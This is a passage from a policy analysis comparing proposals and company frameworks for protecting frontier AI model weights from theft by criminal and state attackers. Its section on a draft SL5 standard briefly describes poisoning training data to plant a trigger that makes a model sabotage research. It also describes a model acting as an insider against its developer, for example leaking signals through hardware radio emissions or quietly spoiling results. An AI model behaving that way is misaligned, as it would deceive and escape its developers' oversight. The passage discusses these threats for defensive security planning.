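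A drafter could fix most of this by writing RAND's definition of OC4 into the law. Legislators may dislike doing so, because they would be publicly admitting that the law doesn't require protection against the best foreign intelligence services. But vague wording wouldn't make companies any safer from those services, and a court would have to decide later who should have stopped them.

The description could also include attackers' tactics and techniques, as well as their budgets and headcounts. IAPS describes an approach that compiles these tactics and techniques from real cases and from research into what is possible. A regulator could attach such a catalogue to its definition of OC4 and keep the sensitive parts secret, as the NRC does.

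### The milder options

The procurement plan, SecureAI, would apply only to developers whose models federal agencies use. Agencies already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, but the developers don't have to apply the full set of federal controls where they build the models. Under SecureAI, the White House budget office would issue a policy, and the office that authorises cloud services for federal use would add a branch for AI. Accredited outside assessors would audit each developer, and an authorisation might last two years. A developer that failed to fix a problem could lose the right to serve agencies.

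The required level depends on how sensitive the government's data is and how much damage a compromised model could do. A model that handles personnel records would need something equivalent to SL1 to SL3, one that handles law enforcement or critical infrastructure data would need SL4, and one that handles secret and top-secret material would need SL5. The lowest band is wide, covering attackers from amateurs to crime syndicates. The bands make sense for protecting the government's decisions, which is the purpose of the scheme, but they wouldn't protect the public from someone who stole a model. A model that could help design a pathogen would need no more than SL3 if the only agency using it sorted job applications.

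Under the industry plan, developers would form a consortium, write common standards and certify one another's compliance through outside auditors. Officials could attend without a vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the findings, and the consortium could withdraw a certificate and say why. The electricity industry's own body ran similar voluntary standards for reliability for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. The body asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005. Industry could therefore write the detailed controls for AI while a government named the attacker and enforced the result. None of the three schemes quite describes this arrangement.

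The last option has no common requirement. The government would help with technical standards, threat intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting, and companies would choose their own security. Mitch and colleagues compare the four as follows:

| Option | Attacker or level | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | "Sophisticated nation-state actors", with SL3 and SL4 in a footnote | High | High | Low |
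| SecureAI | SL1–SL3, SL4 or SL5, by sensitivity of data and use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Left to the consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Left to each company | Low | Low | High |

The mandatory plan, SAFE-AI, gets the best rating for security because it would bind every developer above its thresholds, even though its footnote stops at SL4 and the voluntary procurement plan goes up to SL5. A company that found SL5 too demanding could decline secret government work, so raising the procurement standard might leave fewer companies under it.

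These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They couldn't say which type of programme produces the best security, because they had too little data on how well the regulated companies resist attacks. They also concede that industry might be better at finding the most cost-effective controls, and that the government may lack the expertise to keep its requirements up to date. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. A ten-year-old description of an attacker would be a poor guide to the attackers an AI developer faces now.

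### After Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had judged the cyber capabilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release. That made it more urgent to secure models inside companies, since the most dangerous ones might never be released. Two proposals from that year respond to the problem in nearly opposite ways.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post in the newsletter Attack Surface, names an attacker but doesn't ask a government to impose the standard. Instead, frontier developers would jointly commit to a minimum standard that could defeat OC4 attackers for any internal model riskier than their leading public one. The post lists models whose safeguards have been removed for testing, models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, models that help run the company's own research, and more capable or permissive versions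 for specialists such as cyber defenders. Companies would keep an inventory of these models and screen each one for what it can do, which internal systems it can reach, and what a thief could do with it.

The post estimates that developers' current security is broadly equivalent to SL3, so the OC4 floor would require them to move up a level. That estimate may be generous. According to the same post, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company launched its limited-release programme. Gaining access to a model isn't the same as copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to deal with insiders, and misuse of a contractor's access is close to an insider threat. The incident also illustrates why a company's claims about its own security level need checking.

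The post asks companies to act partly because it says there is "no current indication that the government will compel action", though it expects the government to contribute expertise and money. The minimum it proposes would be easier to adopt than SAFE-AI, since it needs no legislation and covers only the riskiest internal models. But rival companies would have to adopt it together, with no regulator to punish one that didn't, so most of the competitive problem described above would remain.

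Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, addresses the White House instead. They warn that most frontier companies are vulnerable to "highly capable state and criminal actors" and want protection that matches the risk to national security. They recommend technical standards for high-security data centres, a small pilot to find out whether customers can use a model under advanced protection and at what cost, and voluntary help from the NSA in detecting threats. They don't set a level of protection that developers must reach.

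The playbook is weaker than SAFE-AI as a requirement, though it may be a sensible first step towards one. A government that named OC4 tomorrow would have little idea what compliance would cost, and it could learn this from the pilot. Rosen and Covino also want Congress to give CAISI a legal footing and at least $84 million a year, because it lacks the authority and resources for its present work. SAFE-AI would make CAISI an inspector of the whole industry.

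### Borrowing from nuclear regulation

The NRC's design basis threat is the obvious model for a government that names the attacker. No published proposal for AI developers seems to use that term, although a little-known one may exist. People who borrow from the nuclear industry have mostly taken other ideas.

*Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security* (Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies, 2023) warned that frontier developers couldn't withstand well-resourced attackers on the scale of nation-states. It proposed a voluntary set of practices in three companies by 2026, an industry-wide commitment by 2027 and government enforcement by 2030. It borrowed from nuclear security the rule that two people must jointly control sensitive actions. The threat from well-resourced attackers is its reason for a standard, but the standard itself is a list of practices.

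Two papers from 2024 also treat security requirements and named attackers separately. *From Principles to Rules* discusses a legal duty to install certain security controls, and cautions that nobody yet knows how feasible many attacks on AI systems are or how well the defences work. *AI Emergency Preparedness* names an attacker, a nation-state that steals the weights of a powerful American model, but uses the theft as a scenario to test the federal government's ability to respond.

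*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) borrows the NRC's treatment of accidents and near misses. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Anything that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then investigate and order every relevant developer to improve its security and safety procedures. The claims can be quite precise about a person's skill, specifying for example a technical user who isn't a cybersecurity expert, but that person is a customer misusing the model rather than a thief stealing it.

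The method would still suit a named-attacker requirement. If a developer claims that it can defeat OC4 and a lone contractor gets in, the breach clearly weakens the claim, even if the contractor takes nothing. The regulator would learn this long before a state service tried to get in. Ortega acknowledges that the method would give developers a reason to make as few claims as possible. Naming the attacker in law would partly prevent this, because every developer would have to make the same central claim.

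### Is compute a good measure of danger?

SAFE-AI uses training compute to decide which developers must defend against states, and compute is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. Better training methods let companies produce the same abilities with fewer operations. If those methods halved the operations needed each year, matching the Tier 1 model in the example above, which took 2.4 × 10^26 operations, would take only 6 × 10^25 two years later. The new model would be in Tier 2, where the regulator wouldn't require protection against states. It would be just as useful to a thief, unless the world's defences had improved.

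Compute is also a poor way to distinguish versions of the same model. A company can remove a model's safeguards, or train it further on cyberattacks, with a small fraction of the original computation. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites GPT-5.4 Cyber, which OpenAI made by adding cyber capabilities to GPT-5.4 and relaxing its restrictions. Both models would almost certainly be in the same tier. A small model trained for one dangerous task in biology could fall into Tier 3, while a huge model that was mediocre at everything fell into Tier 1.

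One argument for using compute is that a regulator can know the planned amount before training starts. Tests of what a model can do come only after the weights exist and could have been stolen. A company can't build defences against a state in the week after a worrying test result, so it needs a forecast, and planned compute is one of the few available. Compute is also harder to fudge than a test that the company designs and marks itself, because an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the time they ran. Mitch and colleagues describe it only as "one straightforward approach".

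The former programme for chemical plants worked similarly. The rules covered any site that held more than a certain quantity of a high-risk chemical, and the details of its security depended on the site. The comparison makes compute thresholds look somewhat better than they are, because the chemical programme specified which substances counted, while a compute threshold is more like regulating warehouses by the weight of their contents.

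Compute is therefore best used as a first filter. Every model above the threshold would get the stricter treatment from the start, and a model below it would move up if tests showed dangerous abilities or if the company removed its safeguards. This second step could use the questions that *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes companies ask about their internal models. SAFE-AI's board could also change the thresholds, but it should be wary of raising them merely because the largest models have grown, since a model that could help a terrorist last year can still do so this year.

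A government can name the attacker without using compute to decide which models need protection. The procurement plan sets its levels by how sensitive the data is, and the OC4 floor applies to internal models that are riskier than public ones. A law could use either test, or a better one, and still require developers to stop an OC4 attacker.

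## A draft standard written against the strongest attacker

Neither the SAFE-AI plan nor the OC4 minimum proposed after Claude Mythos covers the most capable state operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with those operations and lists what a developer would have to build, buy and change to withstand them. The draft covers only part of what is needed, but it is probably the most detailed public attempt to derive a set of controls from a named attacker.

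### The people behind the draft

The six authors worked for the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, founded in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. According to IST's *2025 Annual Report*, funding came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Task Force wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't argue that they should all do so now.

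In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a group of around 40 people. By the time the draft came out, more than 100 had taken part, including government specialists, data centre operators and security engineers from frontier developers. The draft thanks 19 of them by name. Five worked for frontier developers at the time, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The 19 also include a former cybersecurity director of the NSA.

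These names show that the authors had good advice, but being listed doesn't commit anyone's employer to anything. The draft says that a person's inclusion doesn't necessarily mean that he or she endorses all of its contents. An engineer who explained why a control wouldn't work could appear on the same list as one who wrote it.

The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May. A web edition, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026), lists a 4 June update but keeps the same version number. The team has since become a separate nonprofit called Security Level 5. It mentions a "next iteration" of the standard in *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a MATS page recruiting research fellows, but no later version seems to be public yet.

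### What the attacker wants

The threat model repeats RAND's description of OC5 almost word for word, including the 1,000 people and the billion dollars. But RAND wrote that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations, while Thiergart and colleagues describe one that "could plausibly thwart" them, without the "most". A contract that used the newer definition would therefore require somewhat more than one that used RAND's.

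The draft also protects more than RAND's levels do. It applies to the weights of "covered models", the research and software that would help a rival build something similar, the data that goes into the models, and the answers that come out. An attacker could poison the inputs or train an imitation on the outputs. The company therefore has to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

The draft standard is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research. At that point, the draft argues, more of a model's value comes from doing research inside the company than from answering customers. Focusing on internal use avoids the problem that serving paying customers requires keeping the weights online. The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network and no part that the public can reach, so it supports only training, research and internal use. If the company also sells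 access to the model, the copy that serves customers must run somewhere else, and a thief would presumably target that copy.

### How an overlay works

The authors wrote their controls as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large American catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many entries in the catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay selects the entries that matter for a particular purpose, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance, without replacing the original text. (NIST is preparing AI overlays of its own.) Here are four examples from the draft:

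| What the NIST control requires | What NIST leaves blank | What the draft fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Entrances with two sets of interlocking doors | Where | Every entry to and exit from a protected zone |
| A mix of different technologies | For which components | Encryption devices between sites, with at least two from different suppliers at each connection |
| Checks for forbidden content in data transfers | What counts as forbidden | Attempts to poison, jailbreak or otherwise deceive an AI model |
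| Cryptographic checks on software before installation | Which software | All code that runs on the AI chips holding the weights |

The third column reflects the attacker's abilities. An ordinary company might put one encryption device between two offices, because few criminals could break it. A state might know of a flaw in that product, or have planted one at the factory, so the draft requires a second device from another manufacturer.

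The draft has 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families, and 20 of them concern either communications or the supply chain. Ten of the controls mostly require the company to follow NIST's existing guidance on supply chains. According to the draft, SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and the full version is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. A company that implemented all 43 controls would therefore still be some way from SL5.

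Using the catalogue makes the draft easier to adopt for organisations that already follow NIST's controls. But it also means that an inspector would mostly check whether a company had followed the controls, rather than whether it could stop the attacker named in the threat model. The draft is therefore largely a prescriptive standard, in the sense used earlier.

### Buildings, chips and staff come first

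The first version concentrates on measures that take years, to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A company can change a password policy in a week, but can't easily add a continuous metal shield to a data centre full of running machines. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a separate report on data centre security, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted". IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also found that the data centres American companies are building are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

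Chips take even longer, because designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory. The draft calls for AI chips that can block the rest of the server from accessing their memory and that decrypt the weights only inside the chip. Otherwise, an intruder who controls a server's main processor may be able to read the memory of the AI chips attached to it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, still depend on the main processor for some of this protection, and commercial chipmakers don't design against physical attacks.

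RAND is more optimistic about facilities that only run models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design that uses one-way data links and strict partitions, and says companies can build such facilities today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security and emergency response. Developers also have to train models and experiment on them, which requires many more people and much more data to move in and out.

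### A cap on outgoing data

Since an OC5 attacker may well get in somewhere, the draft puts the machines that use the weights in a "weight enclave", a separate network inside the SL5 network. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave, as at RAND's SL4. The limit should hold even if nobody notices the theft.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them in less than half an hour at 10 gigabits per second. At 1 megabit per second, copying them would take about six months. That might defeat a criminal group, but the attacker in the threat model can spend years on one operation. To make the copying take three years, the company would have to cut the limit to about 170 kilobits per second, or about 3,500 words of plain text per second. If 10,000 AI agents were doing research in the enclave and shared that limit equally, each could send out about one word every three seconds.

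The right limit depends on how much of the link legitimate work already uses and how quickly the weights lose their value, since a three-year-old model might not be worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues leave the number as an open question. They suggest sending out only results, or high-level plans that less capable models outside the enclave could carry out. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

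The cap would affect training too. Each enclave has to stay in one building, and anything too large for the link must travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Companies that train a single model across several sites need to exchange updates constantly, and the draft concedes that such training may be infeasible. It raises the possibility of carrying the updates between sites once a day.

The restrictions on code would affect researchers' daily work. Nobody may program interactively inside an enclave, so a researcher examining a model's internal workings there can't type a line, look at the result and try another. She has to write the code elsewhere and wait for it to pass testing and be cryptographically signed. People can experiment more freely on the rest of the SL5 network.

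### Two people in every room

A state can also recruit an employee, or send someone in with the maintenance crew. To counter this, the draft requires "Red Zones", rooms based on the rules for facilities where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Red Zones have soundproofing, shielding to stop radio signals leaking out, and no windows unless safety codes require them. The draft forbids wireless devices, cameras and video calls inside. Anyone using the SL5 network must do so from a Red Zone, even in a remote office.

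Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the highest level, the custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. An engineer who gets an alert at three in the morning would have to wake a colleague before fixing the problem. Researchers at the second-highest level would need a custodian to escort them the whole time, and the control doesn't specify how many people one custodian can watch. The company could promote more researchers to custodian, but that would increase the number of people who could betray it.

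Nevo's illustrative figure of 98 percent confidence in each employee shows why the second person helps. If one employee in 50 is disloyal, both members of a randomly chosen pair will be disloyal only about once in 2,500 times. But a state with a billion dollars could study the rota and approach two people who work together, so the company also needs good vetting.

Under the draft standard, everyone would complete a long questionnaire modelled on the government's form for security clearances, and the company would also interview people at the top two levels. It would repeat the screening every 13 months for custodians and every 18 months for the lowest level. But the company could use only the sources that a private employer may lawfully consult, and the draft leaves open whether that is enough without government help. It also leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard,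 and how much monitoring is feasible under state laws in California and Illinois. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme partly because companies can't easily provide the vetting and facilities needed.

### A control that its authors expect to fail

An attacker who can't steal a model's weights may still be able to influence the model through its training data, or through the code and documents it reads while it works, because these come from outside the company. A state could plant text that teaches the model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, then to sabotage the company's research.

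The draft requires the company to hold all outside data in a physically separate area until an automated system has screened it. People review the flagged material, or at least a sample of it. The requirement covers training data, prompts, images, audio, video and configuration files, so a researcher who wanted a new dataset would have to wait for it to clear.

Thiergart and colleagues say, however, that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and that the problem needs research breakthroughs. The draft therefore tells companies to invest in that research as well as screen their data. A developer could follow this control exactly and still accept poisoned data from the attacker the draft names. Screening may stop weaker attackers in the meantime, but a regulator who adopted the list should not treat it as proof of protection against OC5.

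### What the developer still decides

The draft specifies the attacker, but the company decides which models are dangerous enough to need protection from it. The draft covers models that pass capability thresholds "designated by the organization" and supplies no thresholds of its own. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore both follow the standard, with one protecting its model against OC5 and the other declaring that it has no covered models. SAFE-AI instead uses compute thresholds, which are crude but which a company can't change to suit itself.

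The company also chooses which of the facility rules apply. A company concerned mainly about the theft of weights and encryption keys can use a different subset from one that also fears sabotage or the loss of research secrets. The company's own chief security officer or site manager then certifies the building, which the government does for intelligence facilities. The draft raises the question of whether this kind of private certification gives meaningful assurance. A legislator who borrowed the draft would probably want to take the first and last of these decisions away from the developer.

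The draft also leaves out measures aimed at an AI model that works against its own developer. It treats such a model as a distinct kind of insider, which a later version is expected to address more directly. Some existing controls would still help, since a data cap slows down whoever is sending the data. The draft also mentions that an advanced model might signal to the outside by varying the radio waves its hardware emits. Its shielded racks would let out about one ten-billionth of the signal's power.

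But the company can't use background checks and interviews to decide whether to trust a model. The main use case has also included models writing and running research experiments, where a model could secretly spoil the results without sending any data outside. An earlier prototype, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, listed "AI as Insider Threat" as an optional assumption that would add controls.

### Reception so far

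No developer, cloud company or government agency seems to have publicly endorsed or adopted the draft, though some may be using parts of it in private. The Institute for Security and Technology names no adopter in its annual report, though it had every reason to name one. It does quote an unnamed security chief at an AI company who encouraged the work, but encouragement is much weaker evidence of adoption than a decision to rebuild a data centre would be.

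The closest the proposal has come to official attention is a speaking slot at a July 2026 workshop on AI data centres. The agenda, published by NIST (2026), lists a talk by co-author Luis Cosio on "AI705", an adaptation of the intelligence agencies' facility rules to AI data centres. An invitation to speak doesn't mean that NIST supports the proposal. A few days after the workshop, NIST released its own draft on the security of such data centres.

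Published criticism is also scarce, but *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that terrorists with stolen weights would be more dangerous than a rival state, which is a reason to question whether companies should put the strongest attacker first. Controls strong enough for OC5 should stop terrorists too, but a company that spends years building them could neglect cheaper defences it needs today.

The team that wrote the draft may also run its first real test. It says on the MATS page that it is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, whom it doesn't name. A job advertisement, Rezi's *Recruiter at Security Level 5*, gives 2027 as the target for a full-scale one. The fellows' possible projects include setting up an isolated network and measuring how productive researchers are when they work on it. That would give a first figure for an effect on productivity that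 the draft describes only in words.

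## Developers that choose their own attacker

While the SL5 team designs for the strongest attacker, frontier developers have been choosing which attackers to defend against. They state their choice in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie a company's safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR, which originally proposed such policies, counted twelve by December 2025. All but the one from the South Korean company Naver covered the security of model weights. Companies can rewrite their policies whenever they like, and several have done so.

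### Why a developer might choose well

A developer's security staff know which servers hold the weights, which researchers need to read them, and which old test machine still has a copy. A regulator would have to learn this company by company, and some of it would be out of date before a rule took effect. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about its safety and the kinds of attacker that argument should address.

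The better argument is that the right attacker depends on the model. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as a way to address risks in proportion to their severity. Suppose a model can help a biology student produce a known pathogen. A terrorist group without scientists would gain a lot by stealing it, but a state weapons laboratory would gain little, since its staff already know how to produce the pathogen. The developer could reasonably prepare for the terrorists and not the state. If its next model can replace a world-leading weapons specialist, the laboratory also has a reason to steal it, and the developer should prepare for both. A law that named the same attacker for both models would waste money on the first if it chose OC4 and leave the second exposed if it chose OC3.

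This reasoning accounts only for how the thief would use the model. A state could also steal the first model to study how it works, or lose its copy to someone more dangerous. A developer that chooses which attacker it must stop also chooses its own security costs, and this conflict of interest is why people want a regulator.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives another reason to think that voluntary standards can work. He argues that good practice spreads through hiring (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take an interest. But he also calls the competitive pressure against good practice "very real", and proposes legislation. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic likewise recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue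 for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. So even Anthropic, which has probably published more than any other developer about the attackers it prepares for, doesn't defend voluntary standards as the best permanent arrangement.

### Anthropic's list and RAND's categories

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) contained probably the most explicit list of attackers in any developer's policy, but that list is no longer in force. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) applied, among other cases, to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal the models' weights.

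Anthropic counted hacktivists and terrorist organisations as in scope, along with the criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state programmes mentioned earlier. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days. It reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm, which is the argument about the weapons laboratory. In a footnote, it also excluded any employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

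RAND's categories make it easier to see what this scope covered:

| RAND category | In scope under ASL-3? | Unclear case |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Yes | None of importance |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | Yes, including untargeted state campaigns | None of importance |
| OC3: crime syndicates | Yes | A syndicate that bribes an employee who can reach the weights |
| OC3: insiders | Only those who can't get access to systems that process the weights | An engineer at a cloud company that hosts the weights |
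| OC4: standard state operations | No, if they target Anthropic | A corporate espionage team with an OC4 budget |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | No | None of importance |

The insider row matters most because RAND's OC3 insider starts with significant access, and so resembles the employee Anthropic excluded much more than the one it included. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3. Anthropic's ASL-3 promise alone can't support the earlier estimate that developers' security is broadly equivalent to SL3.

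A bribe can involve one attacker whom Anthropic's policy covers and another whom it excludes. Its exclusion for states mentions the compromise of insiders, but the policy has no matching sentence about criminals. If a gang paid a researcher to copy the weights, Anthropic could attribute the theft to the researcher, an excluded insider, while a critic could attribute it to the gang, which is in scope. This is a realistic case, given RAND's high score for bribery at OC3.

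The cloud engineer is even harder to classify. Anthropic required itself to document how models running on a partner's computers would meet the same criteria. But the main list refers to "internal employees", while the footnote defines an insider's risk by access to the relevant systems. An engineer at the hosting company who has such access is either an excluded insider or an outsider who might belong to a corporate espionage team. If the host also builds competing models, it has a commercial reason to want the weights.

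Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security or related work, and it planned for independent experts to test the defences. In October 2024 it had also published a non-binding list of planned controls (Anthropic 2026), including decoy weights, sweeps for listening devices and a rule that several people must approve access to the real weights. Several of these resemble RAND's controls for SL3. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard.

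### Promises and recommendations in version 3

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 keeps this separation but does not list which attackers are included and excluded, and its wording on theft changes with the model's capability.

For models that help with known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the industry make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights, and it expects to meet this recommendation itself. The recommendation calls for precautions against "opportunistic theft", a phrase close to RAND's description of OC2.

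Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for the industry differ at the next threshold, a model that can substitute for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. It recommends that the industry protect even against well-resourced attackers, probably "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

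The last threshold is a model that automates AI research. At this level, the industry recommendation covers attackers backed by top-tier states and employees with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, and to log and analyse all important development work. The company reported in April 2026 that it had launched the research projects. This research is useful, but it won't protect the weights until it produces a working defence.

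SL4 also seems too low for this last recommendation, because a top-tier state that badly wanted a model able to automate AI research could mount an OC5 operation. Anthropic says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers, so it may intend a higher level here, but a drafter who copied only "SL4" would lose that qualification.

Anthropic would also drop some attackers from the list for political reasons. Developers and other actors that follow a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This makes sense if the main fear is that a thief would use the model recklessly, because a thief who kept to the regime would have to apply similar safeguards. But somebody has to judge whether the regime is credible. A state that left it could become an attacker again within days, and a company that had relaxed its defences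 might need years to rebuild them.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, treats weight security partly as a barrier against the company's own models. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a model that automates AI research and its redactions would keep readers from judging the risk. However, Anthropic's own leadership and oversight bodies decide whether a report meets both conditions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of those bodies, can request a review at other times and must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. A third party also conducts a separate yearly review, but it covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

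Anthropic also publishes goals that outsiders can check more easily. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes the goal that Anthropic find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company says it met this goal in October 2026, about three months early. A comparable goal for theft might be to give a test team the staff, money and time of an OC4 operation and report whether the team got the weights.

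### The other developers

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) starts from capability levels at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. For misuse risks, the company now asks for "Security Level 2+". According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this means RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

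Those two additions are almost exactly RAND's OC3, the category of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop, so the name is puzzling. Perhaps the company has added some of the SL3 controls without claiming that they would usually work. An auditor would need to know whether it makes that claim, because measures against insiders could mean anything from a training course to a system that prevents any one person from copying the weights alone. The commentary welcomes the higher standard but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

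Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was current in December 2025 and which METR quotes, sets two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs "appropriate security controls" during development. A model at "Critical" could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The second rule makes sense for preventing theft, since someone can steal a model that has no customers. But "appropriate" names no attacker, much like the wording of an attacker-agnostic law, so OpenAI chooses the attacker through its own threat models, which an internal advisory group approves.

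The main differences are easier to see side by side:

| Framework | Attackers named | Attackers excluded | Trigger | Link to RAND | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025, history) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, insiders without access to weight systems, untargeted state campaigns | Targeted state operations, about ten state-backed groups, insiders with access to weight systems | Help with known weapons, or advanced AI research ability | RAND's report among its guidance | Planned independent tests, reported to management |
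| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026), own plan | Individuals and small teams at the first threshold | No list | Known weapons, new weapons, automated AI research | None in the plan itself | Yearly review of procedure, outside review of some Risk Reports |
| Anthropic 3.4, industry recommendation | Well-resourced teams, then state-backed teams and all insiders | Actors bound by a credible safety regime | New weapons, automated AI research | Roughly SL4 | Third parties should judge the developer's argument |
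| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026), misuse risks | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | States, by implication | Misuse capability levels | SL2 plus extra measures | Limited, according to the commentary |
| OpenAI Version 2 (as of December 2025) | None in the threshold rules | None in the threshold rules | High and Critical capability | None in the threshold rules | Internal approval of threat models |

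Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia also have policies on weight security. When they define dangerous capabilities, several of these companies describe quite precisely the users a model might help. Meta's scenarios include small cells of low or moderate skill carrying out complex biological work, and Microsoft considers whether a model would help someone with a science education produce a known weapon. But the person who steals the weights could be someone else. For example, a state service might steal a model that a terrorist cell later uses. A framework that describes only the user therefore doesn't name the attacker its security must stop.

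METR's comparison also shows what companies say they'll do if their safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon and xAI have them only for deployment, and Nvidia only for development. The promise to halt development is more useful against theft, because if a company with inadequate security cancels a launch but keeps training, a thief can still take the weights from its servers. METR recorded only whether each policy contained these elements, so its comparison doesn't distinguish weak conditions from strong ones.

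### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by six researchers at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, went further and graded the twelve frameworks. The researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored every company on each one. For each of the 780 scores, they gave a supporting quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement.

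They wanted each framework to require a measurable level of protection once a model shows a measurable sign of danger. To guard against theft, for example, a company might commit to being able to stop an OC3 attacker once its model gives novices a certain amount of help on a biology test. An outsider could then ask whether the model had reached that threshold and whether the company could stop that attacker.

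Few commitments came close to this. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. On safeguards, which include security against theft, the median was 21 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. A company that hasn't fixed its containment target can set it after seeing what its security team built.

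The scores measure documents and not defences. The researchers recorded whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality or checking that the company kept it, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. A developer with excellent security and a terse policy would score badly. Nor is 100 percent a realistic target for such a young field. A fairer comparison is the 54 percent that a company would get by copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion, three times the median. (The grades also predate Anthropic's version 3 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1.)

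### Whether companies lower their own targets

The main objection to this approach is that a company can switch to a weaker attacker when the first one becomes inconvenient. SaferAI found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell sensible revisions from retreats when a company publishes no change log. Anthropic publishes one with reasons, so it is the easiest company to check and probably looks worse than less open rivals as a result.

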